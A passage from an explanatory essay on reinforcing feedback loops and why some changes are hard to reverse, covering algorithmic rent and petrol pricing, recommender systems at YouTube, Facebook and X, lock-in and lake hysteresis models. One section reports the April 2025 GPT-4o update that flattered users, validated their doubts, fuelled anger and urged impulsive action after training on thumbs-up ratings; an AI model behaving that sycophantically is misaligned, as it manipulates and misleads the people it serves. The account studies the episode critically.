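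High prices may also outlast the arrangement that produced them. RealPage can still train its models on data more than a year old, and for now much of that data comes from the period when, according to the government, its software was helping landlords align their rents. A model trained on those rents may use them as a baseline. Replacing the software might not help for long if the new programs can also learn. When Calvano and colleagues gave their trained programs new partners, prices fell sharply at first, but then the programs learned to raise them again.

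## Recommender systems that amplified what they measured

A pricing program learns from the sales its own prices bring in, and a recommender system learns from people's reactions to what it has already shown them. On a video site or social network, the system typically repeats four steps:

1. It predicts how each user would react to each available item, for example whether they would click, comment or keep watching.
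2. It ranks the items by those predictions.
3. Users react mostly to the items near the top, and people who make videos and posts notice what does well and make more of it.
4. The company trains the system on the new reactions.

The feedback is reinforcing when a high rank earns an item the reactions that keep it there.

### How a small lead grows

Suppose a site offers two videos, A and B, and 60 of every 100 viewers would enjoy B more. By chance A has 11 clicks and B has 10, so the site lists A first. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) describes a simulation in which an item in second place has only $2^{-0.8}$, or 0.57, of the appeal it would have in first place. At that rate, a viewer picks B only if they value it at least 1.74 times as much as A. If 30 of the 60 who prefer B like it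 that much, 70 of every 100 viewers choose A. After 1,000 viewers, A leads by 711 clicks to 310, and a site that treats clicks as preferences would conclude that about 70 per cent of viewers prefer A, although 60 per cent prefer B.

Chaney and colleagues simulated communities of 100 users whose tastes stayed fixed. When they trained a recommender once, similar users' choices became slightly more alike for a while. When they retrained it at every step on the behaviour it had influenced, choices kept growing more alike, past the point that suited the users best. Users whose choices converged more tended to get less out of the system.

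People's interests may change too. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, gave each simulated user an interest $\mu$ in each item and a probability of clicking on it of

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\mu}}$$

In the simplest case, a click raises the user's interest by a small amount $\delta$ and ignoring the item lowers it by $\delta$. If the user clicks with probability $p$, each showing changes the interest by $\delta(2p-1)$ on average, which is positive when $p$ is above one half and increases with $p$.

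Suppose a user's interest is 0.2 in topic A and 0 in topic B, and $\delta$ is 0.01. A system that always shows whichever topic interests the user more will show only A. The table shows the average path.

| Times A has appeared | Chance of a click on A | Chance of a click on B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 50% |
| 200 | 63% | 50% |
| 400 | 80% | 50% |
| 600 | 95% | 50% |
| 800 | 99% | 50% |

A real user might happen to ignore A often enough at the start for the system to switch to B, and the user's interest in B could then grow instead. In the full simulation, which had 100 items and showed five at a time, every system designed to pick interesting items soon narrowed both its selection and the user's strongest interests to five items. Jiang and colleagues found that the best remedies were to keep trying random items and to keep adding new ones.

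Their result depends on assuming that interest reinforces itself. People also get bored, and the simulation leaves out this balancing loop. The two models show how the reinforcing loop could work, but evidence about real platforms has to come from other sources.

### YouTube's move to watch time

In March 2012 YouTube began favouring suggested videos that kept people watching, and later that year it extended the change to search results. YouTube reported that its experiments had produced "less clicking, more watching". Viewers were watching over 4 billion hours a month, but YouTube wanted to grow and pointed out that the average household still watched several hours of television a day.

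Watch time was a sensible correction, since a misleading title can attract a click but may not keep a viewer watching. The average time spent on each video rose from 2.96 minutes in March 2011 to 3.95 a year later, according to Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks*, although views and total time on the site fell at first.

However, a minute of watching counts the same whether the viewer is learning something or getting angry. Fortune (2019) reports that in 2016 YouTube changed its recommendations to "focus on satisfaction", which it judged from surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. By 2019 it was also tracking "quality watch time", and executives were discussing how to reward content for responsibility. YouTube could change the formula at any time, but it took years to find out what each formula rewarded.

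### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook's internal documents record such a change in much more detail. In 2017, Facebook began giving emoji reactions, such as "love", "sad" and "angry", five times the weight of a "like" in its ranking, according to *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021). Choosing an emoji takes slightly more effort than clicking "like", so Facebook took it as a sign that the post had made a stronger impression.

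In January 2018, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg announced a bigger change, in which Facebook would promote "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family because research suggested that passively watching videos was bad for people. He expected users to spend less time on the site. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found a second motive in the documents. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook. The two motives are compatible, and neither implies that anyone wanted to make users angrier.

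Under the internal points system, a like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth five, and a significant comment, message or reshare was worth 30. The system then applied multipliers based on how the people involved knew one another. Before multipliers, a post with 200 likes and no comments scored 200 points, while a post with 20 likes and ten significant comments scored 320, even if all ten were angry.

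Publishers soon noticed, and in autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, emailed Facebook about a post listing things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying. The post had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while posts about animals and self-care struggled. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". He had his own reasons to complain, since BuzzFeed had lost 13 per cent of its traffic in the first half of the year, but Facebook's data scientists took his complaint seriously.

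Political parties adapted as well. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50 to 80 per cent negative because of the change. Parties in Spain told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Some European parties said they had even shifted their policy positions to do better on the platform. These accounts come from people with an interest in blaming Facebook, but they describe the third step of the loop, which takes place outside the company's software. A party that had hired people to write attacks might keep publishing them even if Facebook changed its formula overnight.

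The change did some good. Users found posts from close connections more meaningful, and tests in August 2018 suggested that it had slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. By then, though, many users were telling Facebook in surveys that their feeds had got worse.

### What Facebook corrected and what it declined to change

One of Facebook's safeguards was too weak for the posts with the highest scores. When the system classified a post as bad, it could halve the post's score, which was usually enough to push it far down the feed. But a few posts had scores as high as a billion, according to Nieman Lab (2021), and they stayed at the top even after their scores were halved. One employee worried in writing that these "civic demotions" were "not working."

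Staff then worked on the ranking itself. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", which reach people who neither know nor follow the original author. Others focused on the extra weight given to posts that were predicted to attract comments and shares as users reshared them. Early tests suggested that reducing this weight for political and health information would limit the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

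In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed extending the change to other content. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was willing to test it but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff" with meaningful social interactions, as the points system measured them. In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to expected comments and shares on political posts.

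Facebook cut the value of the "angry" reaction to zero about three years after it began counting each emoji reaction as five likes. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence. Nieman Lab reports that users were just as active as before.

### Where ignorance ended

Facebook arguably began the episode in partial ignorance. James Barnes, who left the company in 2019, told Hagey and Horwitz that the platform had become so complex that Facebook didn't understand how the change might backfire. But one employee had asked whether giving reactions five times the weight of likes would favour controversial posts over agreeable ones, and Facebook could have tested that before relying so heavily on the formula.

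By the end of 2018, Facebook had its users' survey answers and complaints from publishers. In 2019, its data scientists confirmed that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Ignorance is a poor explanation for the company's decisions after that. In April 2020, when Zuckerberg made a specific remedy conditional on its effect on engagement, Facebook was knowingly accepting a risk of harm in the areas it left unchanged. This resembles Merton's "imperious immediacy of interest", although the company was correcting other areas at the same time.

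Some of the reluctance may go back further. In The Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (2020), the internet activist Eli Pariser recalls a period of sincere soul-searching at Facebook after 2016 that began to fade in 2018 as the company faced a scandal over users' data.

The memos said that Facebook's ranking change rewarded angry and misleading posts. Facebook answered that the change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed. That is true, but it doesn't refute the memos, because the ranking could have rewarded such posts without causing political polarisation.

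In 2026 a California jury found Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and Google's YouTube liable for harming a young woman's health through addictive design. In June a judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026), and Meta appealed in July, according to Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) accuses Meta of putting growth before safety but warns the verdict's supporters to think about what they are cheering for. The case concerned one person's compulsive use, so it provides little evidence about whether recommender systems make people politically extreme.

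### Does YouTube radicalise its viewers?

The strong claim about radicalisation is that a recommender leads people to more extreme material than they would otherwise have chosen. Researchers tested this on YouTube in two ways. Some ran audits, in which bots or volunteers followed fixed viewing rules while the researchers recorded the recommendations, and found ideologically biased suggestions. Others spent months tracking what real people watched. They found that viewing of radical videos did not increase on average over time or during a session, and that it matched what the same people read elsewhere online.

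Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, explain why neither audits nor viewing histories settle the matter. An audit shows what the system recommends but not what the user would have watched without it, and a viewing history leaves out what the system was offering.

They combined the two methods. From the browsing records of 87,988 Americans, they picked 125 viewing histories, 93 of which included heavy far-right viewing. For each history, four bots logged in and watched the same 60 videos from it, so that YouTube would treat them as the same kind of viewer. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the real person had watched. The other three followed recommendations. One chose the top video in the sidebar, one chose a random video from the sidebar, and one chose a random video from the homepage.

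On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the bot copying the real person. The difference was small for people who watched mainstream news and largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. If the recommender had been drawing these people towards extremes, the bots that followed it should have watched more partisan videos.

A second experiment tested how long past viewing affects YouTube's recommendations. Bots watched 30 or 120 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a moderate viewer's. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 moderate ones, however long the earlier history was. A few still appeared on the homepage after 90. Earlier viewing therefore had little lasting effect on the sidebar, and a viewer who wanted different suggestions there could get them within days.

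These findings are strong evidence about YouTube in 2023, but critics had mostly objected to an earlier version. YouTube changed its recommendations in 2019 and said that this cut the time people spent watching borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50 to 70 per cent. If the figure is right, the old ranking had caused much of that viewing, although it had not necessarily changed anyone's beliefs. Nobody outside the company can recreate the old system to test its effects.

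The design also treats the real person's viewing history as the measure of what they want. Years of recommendations may have shaped those wants, and the recommender probably suggested some of the videos in that history. The experiment shows that the recommender wasn't pushing heavy far-right viewers further at that moment, but it can't show how they came to watch so much far-right content.

### Turning the algorithm off on Facebook and Instagram

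During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to give some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a feed that showed the newest posts first. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023) reports that these users spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Over three months, the change had no detectable effect on their polarisation or political attitudes.

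The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown* summarises related experiments that reduced either reshared content or posts from like-minded sources. Neither change affected political attitudes.

Critics objected that the researchers may have compared the chronological feed with an unusually cautious version of the algorithm, because Facebook had introduced temporary measures against misinformation around the election. The experiment also can't show what would have happened to people who had never used an algorithmic feed, since it lasted only a few months and nearly all the participants had been using one for years.

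### Turning it on at X

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues examined that second problem in a later experiment on X, formerly Twitter, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). In 2023 X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, and the researchers paid 4,965 active US users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off. The table shows how users who had to switch differed, in percentage points, from similar users who did not.

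| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritised issues important to Republicans | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects in the middle column are statistically significant, and none in the right-hand column is. X's algorithm showed more conservative posts, more posts by political activists and far fewer by news organisations. People who switched to it started following conservative activists, and their chronological feeds would have contained 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had not switched. Turning off the algorithm does not remove those follows, so its influence can continue.

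This looks like hysteresis, which could explain the null result on Facebook and Instagram. However, Gauthier and colleagues never turned the algorithm on and then off for the same people. The two columns describe different groups, and users who had chosen a chronological feed may react differently to an algorithmic one. The researchers adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics, but acknowledge that personality could still explain some of the difference.

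The algorithm moved people's views on current issues in one direction, but neither switch affected party loyalty or affective polarisation (hostility towards the opposing party).

Changing which posts people see can affect their hostility toward the opposing party, at least briefly. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 people in summer 2024. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour, which made up about a tenth of what participants saw. For a week, the extension moved these posts down for some participants and added more of them for others.

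Participants rated their warmth towards the opposing party from 0 to 100. Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their comparison group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each effect to at least three years of change in American attitudes, but those attitudes have been changing by only about 0.7 degrees a year. The first effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. Nobody knows whether a month of the same treatment would have had a larger effect or people would have got used to it.

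The reordering did not measurably change how much people used X or how often they liked and reposted things. Facebook had found the same when it stopped rewarding angry reactions. An experiment of this size could miss a small loss that would still matter to a company with hundreds of millions of users, but these results make it harder to argue that a less hostile feed has to be bad for business.

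### Division without a ranking algorithm

People can also divide into camps without an algorithm. In a common kind of opinion model, everyone listens only to people who roughly agree with them. Suppose six people hold opinions of 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 on some scale. In each round, each person adopts the average of their own opinion and all others within 20 points of it.

| Round | Opinions |
|---|---|
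| 0 | 0, 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 |
| 2 | 15, 23, 40, 60, 77, 85 |
| 4 | 23, 29, 42, 58, 71, 77 |
| 6 | 33, 33, 33, 67, 67, 67 |

By round 6, people have split permanently into two groups whose opinions are too far apart to influence each other, even though everyone started in a chain of overlapping opinions and nobody ranked anything. The groups are less extreme than the people who started at the ends, so this model explains division better than radicalisation.

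In Jiang and colleagues' simulation, users' interests drifted to extremes even when the system chose items at random, though much more slowly. In the example with two topics, random choice would show A half as often as the recommender would, so the average user's interest in it would take twice as long to grow. Under those assumptions, the recommender determines how fast interests drift, and removing it would only delay the extremes.

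Such models can't measure how much of the division in a real country comes from ranking, but they show that the presence of polarised users on a platform doesn't prove its algorithm is to blame. The experiments suggest that ranking can shift what people see, whom they follow and some of what they think, by a few points over a few weeks. There is much less evidence that recommenders routinely turn ordinary users into extremists.

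### GPT-4o and flattery

A chatbot can enter a similar loop if its developer trains it on users' approval. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

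The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's conversations with ChatGPT change over time. A thumbs-up has the same weakness as a click, because it records how someone feels at that moment. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, much as YouTube had done in 2016.

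OpenAI, like Facebook, had a warning. Some of its testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because its measurements and a trial with users looked good. The problem was detected far sooner than Facebook's, partly because the change was sudden and users could compare the new version with the one they had used the week before. Willison notes that GPT-4o had received five major updates since its launch. If the flattery had increased a little with each one, it would probably have taken much longer to recognise.

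OpenAI also still had the earlier version, so it could remove the fault without fully understanding it. The episode counts as recovered in terms of the model's behaviour, but the rollback could not undo anything users had done on the model's advice.

Removing GPT-4o altogether was much harder. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it took GPT-4o out of ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some said they had lost a friend or a source of emotional support. Within days, OpenAI restored access for paying subscribers. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite further protests.

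This is a form of lock-in. The April rollback replaced a version that people had used for a few days with one they already knew, while the retirement took away a model that some people had been talking to for more than a year. Some of the protesters may have found GPT-4o better for their work, and wanting to keep a familiar companion isn't evidence that it was harmful. But OpenAI now had to weigh its reasons for removing the model against the distress of people who depended on it.

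## What separated the episodes that were reversed from those that were not

OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering version of GPT-4o after three days, and England got rid of its coypu. But after more than 90 years nobody has found a way to rid Australia of cane toads, and German drivers may still be paying more for petrol because of pricing software. The difference between software and living things therefore doesn't seem to fully explain which episodes were reversed. Since the 1970s, researchers in several fields have looked for better explanations of why some changes are so hard to reverse.

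### The value of waiting

Cost-benefit analysis usually weighs average gains against average losses. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that this can favour acting too soon if nobody can undo the action, because people who act give up the chance to learn something that might change their decision. The OECD describes this "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if the outcome is uncertain and waiting can teach people something.

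Suppose officials are deciding whether to release a foreign species. It has a 70 per cent chance of being harmless and bringing a gain of 10, and a 30 per cent chance of becoming a pest and causing a loss of 20. The average result of releasing it is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, so on an ordinary analysis they should release it. Now suppose a one-year trial in a sealed enclosure would reveal whether the species is harmless, but the delay would reduce the gain to 9. Officials who wait will release the species only if it is harmless, so their average result is 0.7 × 9 = 6.3.

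If they could instead remove a pest after a year, with a total loss of 2, immediate release would be worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 2 = 6.4, slightly more than waiting. In this example, waiting is better only because the release is irreversible.

*On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) explains how the two measures economists use for this effect are related. Quasi-option value is the value that learning adds for someone who waits. Without the trial, waiting would be worth 0.7 × 9 − 0.3 × 20 = 0.3 instead of 6.3, so learning adds 6. The Dixit–Pindyck option value is the net advantage of waiting over acting now, which is 6.3 − 1 = 5.3.

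Both measures depend on a trial that is informative and safe. A simple feeding test could have shown whether cane toads would eat Queensland's beetles. A one-year trial of Nile perch in Lake Victoria would have shown almost nothing, because the population took about 25 years to become noticeable. It would also have been unsafe, because it required releasing the fish into the lake.

### Collingridge's dilemma

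The British scholar David Collingridge described this difficulty for technology in general in 1980. Early on, people can change a technology easily but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they do, "control has become costly and slow", as he put it in a passage quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

Collingridge advised people to choose technologies whose mistakes they can discover quickly and correct at little cost, rather than rely on better forecasting, which he did not think would solve the problem. Many small power stations are safer in this sense than a few huge ones, since a planner who has misjudged demand can stop building. The drawback is the loss of economies of scale. His examples of inflexible technology included nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle, all of which took years to build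 and needed specialised equipment.

Collingridge also noticed that a mistaken decision can produce evidence in its own favour. Planners who expect demand for electricity to grow build extra capacity. Consumers then use more because supply is plentiful, and the growth seems to confirm the forecast. He called this the hedging circle.

Genus and Stirling report the criticism that Collingridge separated technology too sharply from society, and add that he never explained how to decide whose interests count. Another problem is that knowledge did not always come late in the historical cases. Authorities overruled Walter Froggatt's early warning about the cane toad and turned down Fred Soper's early plan to eradicate Brazil's malaria mosquito.

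### Increasing returns and lock-in

Control can become difficult because each person who adopts something makes it more attractive to the next. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagines an island where cars arrive before any rule about which side of the road to use. Drivers choose at random until one side happens to get ahead, and then everyone joins it. Nobody could predict which side would win, and a small payment to individual drivers would not persuade them to switch. In the better-known version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) argues that an economy can get stuck with an inferior technology in the same way.

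The economic historian Douglas Puffert reproduces one of Arthur's examples in *Path Dependence*. The first adopter gets a benefit of 10 from technology A or 4 from technology B. Every ten adoptions of a technology raise its benefit, by 1 for A and by 3 for B. Everyone chooses A because each person compares only the benefits available at the time. After 90 adoptions A yields 19, but B would have yielded 31 if everyone had adopted it instead.

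With Arthur's numbers, delay also makes it more expensive to switch people to B. Suppose the benefits rise smoothly and a government pays people who choose B the difference between A and B until B can compete unaided. If the government acts at the start, the payment begins at 6 and reaches zero after 20 adoptions, for a total of about 60. If it waits until 90 people have chosen A, the payment begins at 15 and reaches zero after 50 adoptions, for a total of about 380.

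Two other economists, Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, objected that B's supplier has a strong incentive to make these payments itself, by selling below cost at first and raising the price once B is ahead. Puffert replies that this requires someone to know early on that B will turn out better, which is often impossible with a new technology. His reply seems right, but the most famous example of lock-in is less well supported than its reputation suggests. The economist Paul David argued that typists were stuck with the QWERTY keyboard although the Dvorak layout was better. Liebowitz and Margolis found that the experiments favouring Dvorak were dubious, and cited studies that put its advantage at no more than 2 to 6 per cent.

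### A model of hysteresis

Lock-in of this kind comes from people's choices, but lakes can get stuck too. In a clear, shallow lake, water plants hold the mud in place and shelter the tiny animals that eat algae, which keeps the water clear enough for the plants to grow. Fertiliser running off farmland may have little visible effect for years before the water suddenly turns murky, the plants die, and fish stir up the bare mud. *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems* (Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues, 2001) describes how plants in the Dutch Lake Veluwe declined around 1970 as phosphorus rose. They returned only in the 1990s. Clear water comes back to such lakes only when nutrients fall well below the level at which it was lost.

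Their simplest model of this is

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = a - bx + r\,\frac{x^p}{x^p+h^p}$$

In a lake, $x$ is the amount of nutrients held in the algae that make the water murky. The inflow of nutrients is $a$, and $b$ is the rate at which they leave. The last term represents a reinforcing loop, in which a murky lake recycles nutrients from its mud. The loop switches on when $x$ gets near $h$, and $p$ determines how abruptly.

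Set $b = r = h = 1$ and $p = 8$. The lake is then in balance when

$$a = x - \frac{x^8}{x^8+1}$$

As $x$ increases from zero, the right-hand side rises to about 0.66 at $x$ = 0.77, falls to about 0.39 at $x$ = 1.20, and then rises again. When $a$ is between about 0.39 and 0.66, the lake can settle in either of two states. If $x$ is slightly above or below the unstable balance point between them, it moves further away from that point.

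| Inflow $a$ | Clear state | Dividing point | Murky state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.30 | none | none |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 1.14 | 1.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| 0.6 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 1.57 |
| 0.7 | none | none | 1.68 |

If $a$ rises slowly, $x$ rises with it until $a$ passes 0.66, and then jumps from 0.77 to 1.64. Reducing $a$ to 0.6 or even 0.5 leaves the lake murky. $x$ falls from 1.20 to 0.39 only when $a$ drops below 0.39. This is hysteresis, meaning that $a$ must fall well below the level that tipped the lake before the lake recovers.

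The table also shows the clear state becoming more fragile before it disappears. At $a$ = 0.4 a storm would have to raise $x$ by 0.74 to tip the lake, but at 0.6 a rise of 0.28 is enough. People may then blame the storm, although years of fertiliser made the lake vulnerable.

A reinforcing loop causes hysteresis only if its slope somewhere exceeds the rate of removal, which here is 1. With $p = 2$ the slope never exceeds 0.65, so the lake changes smoothly and recovers along the same path.

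### What happens to a regulator who acts late

Suppose time in the model is measured in years and the lake starts clear, with $a$ = 0.5. A new farm raises $a$ to 0.7 and keeps it there. After about six and a half years, $x$ passes 1, the dividing point for the old inflow. If the regulator restores the old inflow after six years, $x$ has reached only 0.92 and falls back to 0.50. If the regulator waits seven years, $x$ has reached 1.12 and settles at 1.45 even after the old inflow is restored.

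More than four of those years pass while $x$ rises from 0.65 to 0.9. The lake seems almost stable during this time, so a regulator could easily conclude that the problem has levelled off.

A regulator who has missed the deadline can still reverse the change in two ways. One is to overcorrect. With $a$ at 0.3, $x$ takes nearly four years to fall below 1, and the farm can then return to the old inflow. The other is to reduce $x$ directly. Scheffer and colleagues cite experiments in which temporarily removing most of a lake's fish restored clear water permanently, provided nutrient levels were not too high.

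How quickly the regulator can change $a$ also matters. If the farm can reduce its inflow by only 0.05 a year, starting after six years is too late, because $x$ passes 1 during the first year of cuts. Biggs, Carpenter and Brock reached a similar conclusion with a model of a fishery. According to the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Turning back from the brink* (2010), managers who could cut fishing quickly could still stop a collapse after it had begun, but those who relied on restoring shoreline habitat, which is slow, had to start long before.

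Crossing the threshold is therefore not immediately fatal. Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*, worked out how long a system can safely stay beyond it. If the excess rises slowly to a peak $R$ and falls again, and the whole excursion lasts for time $t$, the system returns as long as

$$d\,R\,t^2 \le 16$$

Here $d$ is the square of the system's recovery rate divided by its distance from the threshold, measured just before the threshold. For the lake, $d$ is about 13.8, so an excess can safely last about 11 years if it peaks at 0.01 and about five and a half if it peaks at 0.04. These figures come from an approximation for small, slow excursions. *Constraining safe and unsafe overshoots in saddle-node bifurcations* (2024) found that the safe time shrinks faster when the excess is large.

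### Early warning signals and false alarms

A regulator would want some warning before the lake tips. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) suggested that very different systems might show the same warning signs. Near a tipping point, a system takes longer to recover from small disturbances, its fluctuations grow, and each measurement resembles the previous one more closely.

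In the lake model, this warning comes late. When $a$ is 0.3, the correlation between one year's deviation from the clear state and the next year's is 0.37. When $a$ reaches 0.6, more than four fifths of the way to the tipping point, the correlation is still only 0.48. It is 0.71 when $a$ reaches 0.65, but by then almost no time is left. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) likewise found that in systems with several interacting variables, the usual signals may appear only very close to the threshold.

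The early evidence for such signals was statistically flawed because researchers often looked for them in records of systems known to have collapsed. Finding rising fluctuations before famous collapses doesn't show how often fluctuations rise without a collapse following. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, compare this flaw to a California trial in which the prosecutor showed that a random innocent person was very unlikely to match a description, when the jury needed to know how likely it was that a person who did match was innocent.

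In *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) examined long plankton records from nine lakes, including systems that had not tipped, and found that most signals predicted tipping no better than chance. One version of a machine-learning model detected 92 per cent of the approaching transitions in monthly data but gave false alarms for 80 per cent of the other records. If 10 lakes in every 100 were about to tip, it would raise the alarm for 9 of them and for 72 of the other 90. About 11 per cent of its alarms would be right, barely better than the 10 per cent expected from choosing lakes at random. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a regulator who fears a missed collapse much more than a needless intervention might still want such a model.

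They also found that only 4 of 18 plankton communities seemed to have tipped in the way the lake model describes. Others changed abruptly without signs of hysteresis. This classification is a best guess based on observations, but it suggests that hysteresis may be less common than its prominence implies, even in lakes.

Some false alarms are unavoidable. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identified classes of systems that always show early warning signals despite having no tipping point. Even systems with a real tipping point may not give a useful warning. Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, tested the signals on ten honeybee colonies, five of which collapsed after a mite infestation. They scored each indicator from 0 to 1 on how well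 it distinguished the colonies that collapsed from the others, with 0.5 equal to guessing. The standard signals scored between 0.32 and 0.53. Average temperature did best at 0.66, but ten hives are too few to give that result much weight. In simulations, reliable signals took over four years of data to emerge, which is far too long for a useful warning about a hive.

Better signals would not have helped much with introduced species, because the theory behind them concerns systems that drift slowly towards a threshold, and an invasion usually starts with a sudden arrival.

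### Self-replication and speed

Self-replication is the most obvious difference between the invasive species and the financial episodes. It produces an extreme form of hysteresis, because ending the imports does not remove the animals already there. The coypu and Brazil's mosquito show that such an episode can still be reversed, although those involving cane toads and Africanized bees have not been. But self-replication raises the standard for success, because a pest can recover from the loss of 99 per cent of its population, whereas closing 99 per cent of a bad trading position solves most of the problem for good.

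Petrol prices are a counterexample in the other direction. Nothing replicates itself there, yet nobody has reversed the rise in margins.

Speed is a less reliable guide to whether an episode could be reversed. The Flash Crash took minutes and prices mostly recovered that afternoon, while the cane toad advanced at a few dozen kilometres a year and nobody stopped it. The fastest episodes were often the most recoverable, probably because very fast systems tend to be software or markets, where somebody can halt the process and a record survives of the earlier state, rather than because speed itself helps. Fast episodes also leave people little time to come to depend on the new state for their livelihoods. Speed alone gives little protection, as Knight Capital showed when it lost over $460 million in 45 minutes.

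Comparing speed with detection delay separates the episodes better, but only in some cases. Delay matters a great deal when the regulator's capacity is limited, but hardly at all when one action can undo any amount of growth. Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days, before many people had come to rely on that version. The Nile perch population had doubled about 26 times when its boom began, and the price of the textbook about flies had doubled about 17 times before anyone corrected it. Both were very late, but the book's price was back to normal the next day because somebody only had to enter a new number. Early detection can also be wasted, as it was with Soper's mosquito.

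### Who could stop it, and what was left to restore

OpenAI could replace GPT-4o on its own authority, but no one had authority over every pond in northern Australia where cane toads could breed. Whether one party can stop an introduced species depends largely on geography. Glaciers and the sea confined South Georgia's rats, but nothing kept new coypu out of the wetlands near the Po delta.

Facebook is the main counterexample. It could have changed its ranking formula at any time, but it hesitated for years because the formula also served its business. Recovery also doesn't always need a single controller. The market recovered in May 2010 even though no one ran all of it, and one exchange's automatic pause may have helped.

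Knowing a system's earlier state helps much more if somebody has kept a copy of it. OpenAI had the previous model, and exchanges had a record of every trade. Biologists have good records of the fish that lived in Lake Victoria before the perch boom, but they can't use catch figures to bring back an extinct species. Zoos had kept living tree snails from Moorea, so conservationists could return some to the island. In the petrol and rent cases, the earlier state isn't even known.

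### Dependence and damaged remedies

The Nile perch fishery is the clearest case of people coming to depend on the new state, but such dependence isn't necessary for a change to last and doesn't always prevent its reversal. Cane toads have persisted even though hardly anyone needs them, and OpenAI eventually retired GPT-4o despite some users' attachment to it. England won over its 24 coypu trappers with a bonus, but paying off a whole region's fishing industry would be much harder.

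Sometimes the episode also made itself harder to correct. Australia's rabbits evolved resistance to myxoma virus, so the virus became less effective with each outbreak. Facebook judged proposed fixes partly by their effect on engagement, the measure that had caused the problem. Knight's engineers removed the correct code from seven servers while trying to fix the eighth.

People can recover from a faulty remedy if they can withdraw it, as China did with its circuit breaker. The 1987 crash overwhelmed the order systems that buyers needed, but trading became orderly again.

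### The cases compared

The table grades the main cases as of late 2026. "Noticed late" means late relative to the speed of the process, and "earlier state available" means people could still restore most of that state.

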